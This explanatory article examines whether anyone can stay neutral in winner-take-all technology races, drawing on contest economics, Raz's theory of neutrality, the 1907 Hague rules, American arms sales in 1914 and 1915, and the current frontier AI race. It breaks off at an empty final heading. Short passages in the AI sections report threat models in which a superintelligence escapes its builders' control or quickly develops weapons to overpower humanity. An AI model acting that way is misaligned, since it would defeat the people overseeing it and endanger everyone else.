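# Neutrality and Abstention in Winner-Take-All Technology Races

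## What is a winner-take-all technology race, and who can stay out of it?

A technology race is a contest in which two or more parties, such as lone inventors, companies or states, work toward the same invention or capability, and each gains by getting there first. A race is winner-take-all when the first to finish gets all or nearly all of the prize. The prize may be a patent or a market, or it may be a weapon or other technology that could give its first owner power over everyone else, including people who never entered the race.

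Races for power raise a moral question for people who could join one but would rather not. Scientists have turned down weapons work, and firms have turned down military contracts, hoping to stay out of the contest. Critics reply that nobody who could contribute can stay out, because one side will win anyway and a refusal helps decide which. Whether the critics are right depends on what the prize is, who refuses, and what "neutral" means.

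### The prize

Contests can be winner-take-all to different degrees, which *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) expresses in one formula. Two contestants spend effort, and their performance depends on both effort and luck. A contestant who performs at level *a* against a rival's *b* receives the share *aʳ* / (*aʳ* + *bʳ*) of the prize, where the exponent *r* sets how heavily the contest rewards being ahead. When *r* = 1, the prize is split in proportion to performance, so a contestant who performs at 60 against a rival's 40 gets 60 percent. When *r* = 5, the same contestant gets 88 percent. As *r* grows without limit, the better contestant's share approaches 100 percent, however narrow the lead.

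People compete differently when the winner takes all. For a contest with a prize worth 100 and a modest amount of luck, Cason and colleagues calculate that two rational contestants would each put in 70.7 units of effort, at a cost of 50. An even chance at the prize is worth 50, so on average they gain nothing. If the same prize is divided in proportion to performance, each puts in 34.6 units and gains 38. Subjects in the laboratory also worked hardest when the best performer took everything. Competitors may also take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which participants often did so as contests came closer to winner-take-all.

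The standard commercial example is the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for a patent on it on February 14, 1876. Bell got the patent and built a famous company on it, and few people now know Gray's name. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, searched patent office records for modern pairs of applications filed at nearly the same time on the same invention. They found that 10 to 11 percent of patents come out of such a race. In practice, the winner takes less than in economic theory, because two firms seldom claim exactly the same thing. The second to file loses the overlap but often keeps a narrower patent on the rest. Winners went on to do 14 percent more related research than losers, which is a solid but limited advantage.

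Lawmakers also partly decide how much a patent winner takes. In *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, Denicolo' and Franzoni (2010) examine the proposal that the original inventor should share the market with anyone who later makes the same invention independently. They worry that sharing may turn the race into a waiting game and encourage wasteful duplicate research.

The race for the first atomic bomb had a prize that no legislature could control. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler to Britain and the United States feared that Germany would be the first to turn the discovery into a weapon. That fear helped to launch the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. It remained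 the only country with the weapon until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. Like Bell's prize, this one was temporary, but it affected the safety of people whose governments had never had a bomb program, and no court could narrow it afterward.

In both kinds of race, competitors often don't know how far along the others are. The US patent office keeps an application secret for at least 18 months, so a firm may keep racing without knowing it has already lost. Allied physicists spent the later years of World War II racing a German program that had given up on a wartime bomb in 1942.

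### Who faces the choice

People and firms deciding whether to take part in a race may be more or less directly involved, but they all have roughly the same options. A scientist offers labor and knowledge to someone else's project. A firm that sells to an army supplies a racer with a product. A firm deciding whether to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would itself be a racer if it went ahead.

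| Option | Scientist invited onto a weapons project | Firm asked to supply an army | Firm able to build frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take part fully | Works on whatever the project needs | Sells with no restrictions on use | Builds as fast as it can |
| Take part with limits | Works on some problems and refuses others | Sells, with a contract that rules out certain uses | Builds, but caps its pace or withholds some models |
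| Abstain silently | Turns the offer down and gives no reason | Does not bid | Puts its staff and chips to other work |
| Abstain publicly | Turns the offer down and publishes the reason | Announces that it will not bid, and why | Announces that it will not build, and why |
| Oppose the race | Campaigns for a treaty or a ban | Lobbies for a law against the use | Lobbies for limits on every developer |
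| Help the party that is behind | Passes knowledge to the trailing side | Supplies the weaker army | Shares research with the trailing developer |

Several of these can be combined. A firm can build frontier AI and lobby for limits on building it, and a scientist can refuse the work and then campaign against it. A party can also help whoever is behind without picking a favorite. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan concedes that real publication is late and incomplete.

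Abstention means declining to take part when one knows one could. Refusing counts as abstention whether it is done silently or publicly. A firm that sells with restrictions on use is not abstaining, regardless of how it views the uses it prohibits.

The definition leaves out some people and countries that also took no part. A country with no uranium and no physicists did not abstain from the bomb race in 1942, because it could not have entered. A physicist who had never heard of the secret project did not abstain either. Indifference is harder to separate from abstention. It is an attitude toward the result, while abstention is a decision about whether to take part, so an indifferent person may or may not abstain. A chemist who does not care who wins and turns the job down because the pay is poor has abstained just as much as a colleague who turns it down on principle, but someone who never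 considers taking part has not abstained.

Winner-take-all prizes make abstention harder to distinguish from inability. *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) reports an experiment in which more people entered when contestants shared the prize, because a single prize discouraged the weaker ones. A weak firm that stays out of a race it would surely lose meets the definition of abstaining, but it doesn't deserve praise for restraint, because it gives up very little and its absence probably changes very little.

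### Melos, Argos and Machiavelli

The warning against staying neutral is much older than these technologies. In 416 BC, during the war between Athens and Sparta, about 3,400 Athenian-led soldiers landed on Melos, a small island that Spartans had colonized. Thucydides writes in *The Peloponnesian War* that the Melians at first took no part in the war and turned hostile only after Athens plundered their land. The Athenian envoys demanded submission and refused to argue about justice. The Melians asked whether they could be "friends instead of enemies, but allies of neither side".

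The Athenian envoys refused. Athens ruled an empire made up largely of islands, and the envoys argued that the others would see an independent island left in peace as proof that Athens was afraid of it. Melian friendship would therefore do Athens more damage than Melian hostility. Their reason had little to do with any help Melos might give Sparta. The Melians objected that an attack would make enemies of the remaining neutrals, who would expect to be next. The Athenians answered that mainland states worried them little; they were concerned about islanders and their own restless subjects. After a siege the Melians surrendered. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 settlers to take over the island.

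Yet Argos, a mainland power next door to Sparta, sat out the first ten years of the war, and Thucydides writes that the Argives "profited largely by their neutrality". Argos was strong and had a truce with Sparta, while Melos was weak and lay in waters that Athens controlled. How each fared by staying out depended a good deal on what the belligerents could do to it and on what they thought others would infer if they left it alone.

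Niccolò Machiavelli turned the warning into general advice in chapter 21 of *The Prince*, written around 1513. If two powerful neighbors go to war and a ruler who has reason to fear the winner stays neutral, he will fall prey to the winner, and the loser will not want to shelter him because he did not help. If he has no reason to fear either neighbor, he still does better to join in, because the side he helps to win will then be at his mercy. Machiavelli adds that the side asking a ruler to stay neutral is the one that is not his friend. In his example from Greece, King Antiochus urged the Achaeans to stay out of his war with Rome, and the Roman envoy told them that if they did, they would end up as the victor's reward.

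Part of this advice fits a winner-take-all race badly. Machiavelli expects the winner to treat an ally decently because, he argues, no victory is so complete that the victor can ignore justice altogether. But a technology that gave its first owner power over everyone else would make victory that complete, and the winner's allies might then be no safer than the neutrals. (He also warns rulers against joining a stronger power in an attack unless they have to, for much the same reason.) Neither Machiavelli nor the Athenians denied that a state could be neutral; he thought neutrality imprudent, and they thought a strong power need not tolerate it.

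### The argument in four steps

The modern argument goes further and denies that neutrality is available at all:

1. Someone will win the race.
2. The winner will set terms for everyone, including those who stayed out.
3. Each capable party's decision affects who wins, or how.
4. So no decision, including the decision to stay out, is neutral.

Steps 1 to 3 are factual predictions about a particular race, and they can be true of one race and false of another. Step 4 is conceptual because it depends on what neutrality is, so evidence about the race could not establish it alone.

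A winner-take-all race may not produce a winner. US President Donald Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this line in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and answer that at most one party could win, and that perhaps no human party would, since an AI far more capable than people might escape its builders' control. Trump's line also leaves out the possibility that everyone stops, which some abstainers hope for.

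Races also differ in how far the winner's terms reach, and models of AI races make different assumptions about this. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model that Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016, in which a firm values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 1, a firm that loses gets nothing. If *e* is 0, it benefits as much from a rival's success as from its own and has no reason to hurry. A disaster leaves every firm with zero, whoever caused it. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose in each round between a safe move, worth 1 unit of progress, and an unsafe one, worth 1.5, and the company further ahead at the end takes a prize of 100. Only a winner can suffer the setback that its unsafe moves have made likely, while the loser keeps whatever it earned along the way. An outsider therefore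 has a great deal to fear from the first kind of race but almost nothing from the second.

Gan's model gives some support to the claim that each capable party's decision counts, though it deals more with how parties race than with who races. In its illustrative scenario, which is not a forecast, three labs racing one another get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would extend that stretch to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down somewhat, and the risk falls by less than it would under the common rule. Other models give a lone party less influence. In some of the early patent-race theories that Thompson and Kuhn review, a firm with even the smallest head start is certain to win and its rivals quit at once, so whether a laggard quits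 or never enters makes no difference to the winner. Thompson and Kuhn's own data count against those theories, since many real races continue well into development. Still, a "capable" party has to be one that can change the result, and one scientist among thousands may not be able to.

Even where all three factual claims hold, the conclusion does not follow from them alone. Suppose three labs each have a one in three chance of winning, and one withdraws, leaving the other two with a one in two chance each. The withdrawal affected who wins, because the lab that left might have won, but it raised both rivals' chances by the same amount. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defines neutrality as helping or hindering the rival parties to an equal degree, so by his standard the lab that left was neutral between the other two. It would not have been neutral if its engineers had all gone to work for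 one of them. To show that a decision is not neutral because it affects the result, the argument must also establish either that withdrawals in real races always favor one remaining rival over another, or that neutrality requires having no effect at all.

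## Can anyone stay neutral in a race that only one side wins?

Raz defines neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he asks whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. In his main sense of the word, which he calls principled neutrality, a party is neutral only if it can affect how the rivals fare, helps or hinders them equally, and does so for a reason that depends on the effect being equal. A party that meets the first two conditions, whatever its reasons, has what he calls by-product neutrality. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, quotes both definitions and prefers them to looser ones that mean little more than fairness.

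In Raz's sense, only a party that could affect the rivals can be neutral. This weakens the argument that nobody can be neutral, because having an effect cannot rule neutrality out. If neutrality meant having no effect, only the powerless could be neutral, and warring states would have no reason to ask anyone for it. Someone who argues that neutrality is impossible therefore has to show that staying out helps one rival more than another.

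A party's reasons for staying neutral matter less for the result than for what the party will do next. In the earlier example of a lab that withdraws from a race among three equals, the lab's neutrality is a by-product if its investors ran out of money, but principled if it withdrew to avoid favoring either rival. A lab with the second reason will presumably care if its former engineers all start moving to one rival. Principled neutrality can also be self-interested. In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Patten imagines the United States staying neutral between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which is neutral itself. This motive still gives the United States a reason to treat the two sides equally.

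### Neutral but unfair

Raz separates neutrality from fairness with a case from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children are quarreling, and each asks their father for support. The older child is stronger and more resourceful, and will win whether the father refuses to intervene or helps both equally. Montefiore remarks that the weaker child may find this a very odd form of neutrality. Raz accepts that the father is neutral and concludes that a neutral act can be unfair, and that sometimes there is no reason to be neutral.

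How unfair the father is depends on what the quarrel is about. If the children are wrestling to find out who is stronger, he can let the stronger one win without wronging the younger. But if they are fighting over the younger one's toy, he wrongs that child by staying out of it. Technology races differ in the same way. Patent law is meant to reward whoever invents first, so a bystander who lets the better inventor win wrongs nobody. But having better engineers does not give a company or a country any right to rule others. Someone who stays out of a race for that kind of power may be neutral between the racers and still owe help to the weaker one, or to everybody else.

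### Did Uruguay hinder Somalia?

It is often hard to say whether an act helps or hinders at all. Raz's example is Uruguay, which had no relations with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied a commodity useful to both, and only Somalia was short of it. Offering it to both would have helped Somalia more, so by sending nothing, Uruguay withheld more help from Somalia than from Ethiopia. If withholding help is a way of hindering, Uruguay hindered Somalia and could become neutral only by starting to ship the goods. Yet as neutrality is ordinarily understood, a country gives it up if it starts sending militarily useful goods to one side after war has broken out.

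The two verdicts conflict because they use different baselines to judge whether Uruguay helps or hinders. One compares what Uruguay did with what it could have done, and the other with what it had been doing before the war. Iwasa credits Raz with the more damaging claim that there are always several baselines that give conflicting verdicts, and that there is no rational ground for choosing one. If that is right, no party can know whether it is neutral.

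The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied in 1990 that Uruguay hindered neither Somalia nor Ethiopia. Each went to war with rational expectations about its military resources, including which foreign suppliers it could rely on. In his view, a third country hinders a belligerent when it withholds something the belligerent had good reason to count on, and Somalia had no reason to count on Uruguay. Iwasa answers that rational people in the same circumstances can expect different things if they start from different assumptions, so we cannot always use expectations to tell which act is neutral.

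Iwasa's rejoinder limits Sadurski's test more than it refutes it. Somali generals had no sensible reason to plan on supplies from Uruguay, so the test gives a clear answer in that case. It gives no clear answer when a supplier has been negotiating with one side for months, or when a lab has hinted that it might join a race. The test also has a flaw that Iwasa does not mention, which is that expectations can show whether a party has changed course, but not whether its original course was even-handed. If everyone expects a country to arm its ally, the ally's enemy can plan for that, but the country is still not neutral when it sends the arms.

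### Thirty units against twenty

Even with an agreed baseline, a supplier who wants to treat two racers equally has to decide what to make equal. Suppose A has 30 units of resources, B has 20, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total. A then wins with probability 30/50, or 0.60. The table shows how a supplier can change that probability. The two withdrawal rows assume the supplier provided the units it takes away.

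| What the supplier does | A's units | B's units | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 30 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Gives each racer 10 units | 40 | 30 | 0.57 |
| Gives each racer 10 percent more than it has | 33 | 22 | 0.60 |
| Gives 10 units to B alone | 30 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Withdraws 10 units from B | 30 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Withdraws 10 units from each racer | 20 | 10 | 0.67 |

Equal gifts help the racer that is behind, because 10 units add half to B's resources and only a third to A's. For the same reason, equal withdrawals help the leader. Gifts in proportion to what each racer already has don't change the odds, so they fit Raz's definition best, even though A receives 3 units for every 2 that B receives. A supplier who thinks equality means giving both racers the same chance has to give everything to B.

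Patten separates these ideas with the example of a philanthropist who wants to support two worthy projects. The philanthropist can make the inputs equal by giving each project the same amount of money, or try to make the results equal by giving each whatever amount will bring the two closest to equal success. Patten thinks a state should usually be neutral in its treatment of people rather than in its effects on them, partly because almost no policy affects everyone equally. That standard is reasonable for a city handing out playing fields, but it is less reassuring in a race for power, where the losers will care mostly about the effect.

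The more sharply a contest rewards being ahead, the more an equal gift to each racer can change the odds. In Cason and colleagues' formula with an exponent of 5, giving each racer ten extra units lowers A's chance from 88 percent to 81, a drop of 7 points instead of 3. Proportional gifts still don't change the odds. If the leader always wins, equal gifts also have no effect, because A stays ahead. But if a supplier takes more than 10 units from A, A is certain to lose.

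The table also shows how leaving a race can differ from never having entered it. The supplier who withdraws 10 units from B raises A's chance from 0.60 to 0.75. If it had never supplied B, and B had found no other supplier, A's chance would have been 0.75 from the start. The difference is in the baseline. The supplier cut B's chance from 0.40 to 0.25 compared with the day before, but compared with a world in which it never existed, it only stopped helping B.

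In practice the odds may differ too. If B turned down another supplier because it was counting on this one, losing this one leaves B worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. Sadurski's test works well here because B had good reason to expect the units. A scientist who quits halfway through a project may therefore harm it more than one who turned down the job at the start.

A supplier who has helped only one side may be unable to stop neutrally. If it has been giving B 10 units and A none, it has been favoring B, and stopping would favor A, at least compared with the day before. To keep the odds at 0.60, it would also have to take 15 units from A, but it never supplied A with any. It can give notice so that B has time to find another supplier, but this only reduces the effect on B and doesn't make the effect on the two sides equal.

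### Neutral toward whom?

A supplier who gives both racers 10 percent more resources doesn't change their relative odds of winning, but both may finish sooner. That would work against people who want the race to slow down or stop, so a party can favor neither racer and still not be neutral about whether anyone should win.

Iwasa gives a numerical example about governments that also fits this problem. Suppose one citizen wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6. The state can be neutral by providing 1 unit, which is equally far from both. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1, providing 1 unit favors that citizen, and no other amount is equally far from all three. The state could come close to neutrality by providing 1,000 units, which is almost equally far from what each citizen wants, but nobody wants that. Iwasa concludes that with many citizens and many goods, political neutrality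 is almost impossible.

His argument does not rule out neutrality about who wins. If a third racer joins with 10 units, a supplier can still give all three 10 percent more without changing anyone's chance of winning. But his argument does apply to the speed of the race if people disagree about it, because any resulting speed will be closer to what some of them want than to what others want. A scientist who stays out in the hope of slowing everyone down is taking a side in that disagreement, even if the refusal helps no racer more than another.

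### Weapons, or food as well

Anyone who wants to stay neutral also has to decide which goods their neutrality covers. Raz calls neutrality narrow when it covers only the things the parties would not want without the conflict, and comprehensive when it covers everything that bears on the conflict. A country that sells weapons to one side is neutral in neither sense. If it only goes on selling food to that side, it may be narrowly neutral but is not comprehensively neutral, because food helps an army fight.

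Raz argues that a state that claims to be neutral about how people should live needs comprehensive neutrality, because people draw on everything in their lives to pursue a good life. Sadurski answers that conflicts between ways of life can usually be broken down into narrower conflicts over particular resources. His example is a man who cannot become a priest because his government is militantly atheist. Better sports facilities and more foreign travel will not make up for this, so a government that wants to be neutral has to look at what he needs for the life he has chosen. Iwasa objects that Sadurski never shows how a government could do so neutrally, since letting the man become a priest disappoints citizens who want to live in an atheist community.

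A race for power over everyone may have stakes as broad as those in Raz's case, but the means of competing, which are what a supplier provides, are usually narrower. In 1942 hardly anyone needed a plant for separating uranium isotopes except to make a bomb, so a firm could be narrowly neutral by declining to build one for either side. Narrow neutrality fits the chips that train frontier AI less well, because a company would want them for ordinary products even if it had no rivals. Read literally, Raz's definition would therefore let a manufacturer sell its entire output to one lab and remain neutral, even if the chips determined who won. Comprehensive neutrality is too broad, because it would also apply to the lab's landlord and caterer.

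Sadurski's approach suggests a standard between the two, under which a supplier should be even-handed with any good scarce enough to change the odds of winning. Electricity would count where two labs are competing for the last available power plant, but not where there is plenty for everyone. The list of goods would change with the circumstances, and suppliers and racers would argue about what belongs on it.

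### The rules of 1907

Governments have argued about such lists for centuries, because countries at peace want to trade and countries at war want to stop their enemies' supplies. In October 1907, diplomats meeting at The Hague wrote down two sets of rules that were still in use when World War I began. *Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War (Hague, XIII)* (1907) forbids a neutral state to supply a belligerent with warships, ammunition or any other war material, directly or indirectly. This duty of abstention covers the state's own actions. The state also has a duty of impartiality, which requires it to apply the same conditions to both sides' warships in its ports. Neither duty obliges it to stop private exports of arms.

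*Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), which covers land war, likewise lets a neutral state permit private arms sales, but any restriction the state imposes must apply to both sides. A citizen of a neutral country loses a neutral's protection by enlisting in one of the armies, but not by selling supplies or lending money to one side, provided that neither the seller nor the goods come from the other side's territory. A private arms maker could therefore supply one army throughout the war and remain legally neutral, although its government could not give that army any weapons.

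Warships are an exception, because a neutral state must use the means it has to stop anyone from fitting out a ship on its territory to fight a country with which it is at peace. British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, and the resulting dispute went to arbitration in 1872. The English moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick explains in *The Elements of Politics* that an armed ship that leaves port as an export can very easily become a military expedition.

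Sidgwick doubts that any single principle lies behind such rules. Belligerents should not injure countries that are at peace with them, and neutrals should neither help nor hamper either side. Both principles seem obvious, but they conflict over trade. Any trade, even in goods unrelated to weapons, may help a country keep fighting, yet no belligerent can reasonably demand that the whole world stop trading with its enemy. The best solution he can find is to let private traders sell, and to let belligerents seize goods that are especially useful to the enemy or blockade an enemy port. He calls this a "more or less arbitrary compromise" between the two principles.

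He also saw that a neutral can apply a rule with strict equality and still give one side a decided advantage, because the two sides are in different situations. He thinks it is safer to refuse both sides any use of neutral territory that would help them fight. Even then the neutral has to make exceptions, since refusing food and coal to a ship in distress would be inhumane. Refusing both sides equally can also affect them unequally, as the withdrawals in the table show.

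The legal historian Neff (2018), in *A three-fold struggle over neutrality*, reaches much the same view of the law in force in 1914. Centuries of practice had produced detailed rules with no clear idea behind them. The most successful older theory came from Martin Hübner, a Danish lawyer writing in 1759. He held that belligerents and neutrals each have a fixed set of rights, which they may use in full whatever the material effect on the other. On this theory, a neutral that keeps to the rules has done its duty even if one side benefits much more.

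### American arms in 1914 and 1915

World War I soon strained this theory. American companies could legally sell arms to any warring country, but the British navy controlled the sea, so only Britain and its allies could collect them. In January 1915 the chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee forwarded Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan a long list of complaints that the government was favoring the Allies. Bryan answered 20 of them one by one in *Letter from William Jennings Bryan to the Chairman of the Senate Committee* (Bryan, 1915).

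The law supported Bryan, since no rule required a neutral country to stop private arms sales. He added that the president had no power to stop them. German manufacturers had themselves sold enormous quantities of arms for use in the Russo-Japanese War and the recent Balkan wars. In December 1914, the German government had conceded that neutral countries could let war material through to Germany's enemies.

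But Bryan judged similar policies by different standards. The government had discouraged American banks from lending to the belligerents, and he called this neutral because it affected all governments alike. He argued that an arms embargo would be different because it would affect the warring nations unequally. He was judging the embargo by its effects, but he defended the arms sales by their terms. American markets were open equally to every nation, he said, and Germany could not reach them because its navy was weaker than Britain's. In his view, the United States had no duty to make up the difference, and it would be unneutral to try.

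The two policies look different depending on the test.

| Policy | Are the terms the same for both sides? | Effect compared with the open market before the war | Effect compared with no American arms at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sales | Yes | Changes nothing | Helps the Allies |
| Embargo on all belligerents | Yes | Hurts the Allies | Changes nothing |

If neutrality requires only equal terms, both policies are neutral, and Bryan had no reason to call an embargo unneutral. If effects matter, the answer depends on the baseline, as it did for Uruguay. Bryan measured effects against an open market, while the German and Austro-Hungarian governments measured them against a war without American weapons. In April 1915 the German ambassador, Count Bernstorff, published a memorandum, which The Spectator (1915) called very offensive, saying that Americans who wanted "true neutrality" would find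 a way to stop exporting arms exclusively to one side. In June the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Istvan von Burian, made the same complaint in *Austro-Hungarian Protest Regarding Shipment of U.S. Munitions to Britain* (Burian, 1915). He wrote that the Allies were buying on the largest scale while his country and Germany were "absolutely excluded from the American market".

The best defense of Bryan's baseline is that both sides can plan around rules they know when they start fighting, so a neutral who changes the rules later disadvantages whichever side relied on them. This is close to Sadurski's argument from rational expectations. Under the preamble to the naval rules of 1907, a neutral should not, in principle, change its rules during a war unless it has to protect its own rights. In an undated letter, *President Wilson to the Secretary of State*, President Woodrow Wilson agreed with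 Bryan that interfering with the belligerents' right to buy arms "at the present time" would look like an unneutral act. Wilson also drafted the reply to Bernstorff, according to Robert Lansing in *The Counselor for the Department of State (Lansing) to the Secretary*. The reply described any embargo during the war as a direct violation of American neutrality.

Lansing soon succeeded Bryan as secretary of state, and in August he gave Austria-Hungary a more practical answer. He argued that if neutrals had to make up for a belligerent's weakness at sea, they would have to keep judging the progress of the war and cut their trade with whichever side was winning. The duty would also extend beyond arms, since the same argument applies to every other export. He also thought a ban on wartime sales would encourage countries to arm in peacetime. A country with a small army relies on buying weapons if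 someone attacks it, and if neutrals could not sell them, every country would have to stockpile its own.

These are good reasons to think that the United States had no duty to impose an embargo, but they do not show that an embargo would have been unneutral. Later that month Lansing himself seemed to allow that other neutrals might see it differently. In a telegram, *The Secretary of State to Diplomatic Officers in European Neutral Countries* (Lansing, 1915), he asked American diplomats to find out discreetly whether their host countries had banned arms exports during the war and, if so, whether they had done it to keep the weapons for themselves, to avoid making enemies or "to maintain neutrality". In Raz's terms, a country that kept its weapons for its own army would be neutral only as a by-product, if it was neutral at all.

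American actions after the spring of 1915 weakened the country's claim to neutrality. Bryan had warned that people who bought a belligerent's war bonds would want that side to win, and that the country would split into hostile camps. He considered arms sales harmless by comparison, because a manufacturer would sell to either side. But a manufacturer whose only possible customers are the Allies also has a stake in their survival. Neff recounts that American lenders later lent massive sums, almost all of it to the Allies. He adds that some critics in the 1930s blamed bankers and arms exporters for dragging the country into the war. Others, led by the Yale law professor Edwin Borchard, thought the government had tolerated British violations of American rights while holding Germany strictly to the rules. Borchard wrote that the country had been "unneutral" and had suffered for it.

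### When one side is in the wrong

Wilson and Bryan agreed with their critics that the United States ought to be impartial, but many lawyers now think a neutral state may help the victim of a clear act of aggression. Michael Schmitt, in the Articles of War post *"Strict" versus "Qualified" Neutrality* (2023), calls this qualified neutrality and traces it to the medieval doctrine of just war, which obliged other rulers to help whichever side had the just cause. The United States acted on a similar view when it gave Britain destroyers in exchange for bases before entering World War II. Schmitt defends the arming of Ukraine on the same grounds. He admits that governments can abuse the idea, since Russia also claims to be acting in self-defense.

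Tang (2026), in *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective*, takes the stricter view that third states must start out neutral in any armed conflict between states, even if they believe one side is fighting illegally, and need a specific legal ground to depart from neutrality. Otherwise, she argues, each government will arm the side it sympathizes with, and wars will escalate. Schmitt may still be right about Ukraine, where the aggression was flagrant. But a state that arms only the victim, even legally, has put something else ahead of neutrality and is not neutral in Raz's sense.

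Someone who stays out of a technology race may face the same choice if one racer would clearly use its victory worse than another. Qualified neutrality is harder to apply there because it depends on identifying an aggressor. A company or country can race without attacking anyone, and each racer can say it is only trying to keep a worse one from winning.

Technology races also lack the fixed starting point that Wilson's argument about timing relied on. A war usually has a first day, so anyone can look up which rules were in force then. A technology race may be years old before most potential entrants know it exists. A supplier can partly make up for this by announcing, before it knows who is ahead, what it will sell, to whom and when it will stop. The racers can then plan for its refusal, which by Sadurski's test will not hinder them. The effect may still be unequal, as that of America's open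 market was.

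## Is the race to build advanced AI winner-take-all?

People who call AI a winner-take-all race may mean that the first company to build the most advanced AI will earn most of the profit, that the first country to have it will gain a lasting military lead, or that whoever first builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will be able to impose its will on everyone else. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, Google has dominated web search for about twenty years, but governments can still make it pay fines.

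### What the first developer would gain

The argument that one company could take most of the profit is based on costs. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but the finished model can serve customers all over the world. The company with the best model can therefore win most of the market and spend the revenue on chips for its next model.

Many customers don't need the best model, which weakens the case that the race is winner-take-all. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding jobs that brought the American developer Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualized revenue. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. If such models stay this close to the best ones at a fraction of the price, AI models could become a commodity, and the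 leading labs would lose their high margins.

Customers have been using open models heavily but paying mostly for closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, were open-weight. It also reports that closed developers took 96 percent of the revenue there between May and September 2025. That share may have shifted since then. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026. Even if closed developers still earn nearly all the revenue, it is divided among several of them.

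The claim about military power usually concerns nuclear deterrence. A country deters attack if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to hit back. Rendall and colleagues review the fear that advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defense that stops every missile. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome, and others who expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. New weapons also have to be procured and produced, and a clever design does not by itself speed that up.

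The boldest claim is that the leader could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it dominate the world. Unlike an ordinary military lead, it would leave rivals unable to resist or even deter an attack. The mechanism usually proposed is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems that do it faster, so a lead of a few months becomes enormous before anyone can catch up. The leader could also run vast numbers of copies of its best system.

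Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, expects the AI systems that emerge from such a loop to be able to "very quickly develop novel weapons" and easily overpower humanity. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes this prediction and notes that many premises behind such arguments remain hotly contested. Cotra's prediction also leaves open whether the systems would use these abilities on their owner's behalf.

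### How close the developers are

The leading developers' public models perform similarly. On September 1, 2026, the top model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, was one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and three points ahead of the best open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware. Which company leads also depends on the test. According to @IT's summary that month of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, OpenAI's Sol ranked first on a test of fixing software bugs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked first on one closer to everyday professional work. The order can also change. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, observes that much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from catching up with the frontier.

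Open-weight models show how quickly others can follow the leading AI developers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Barry made a similar comparison for cybersecurity skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla estimated the gap from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

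| Follower | Gap behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, by task length | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3, on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Ordinary users of open models are further behind than these gaps suggest. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's setup for running it lists at least 64 specialized chips. That rules out most small companies, but not a government or a large rival.

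The table may also understate the leaders' advantage, because it covers only models that outsiders can test. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion), METR's staff saw results from three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public one. Followers may have unreleased models too, so nobody outside the companies knows the true gap.

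### What a six-month lead is worth

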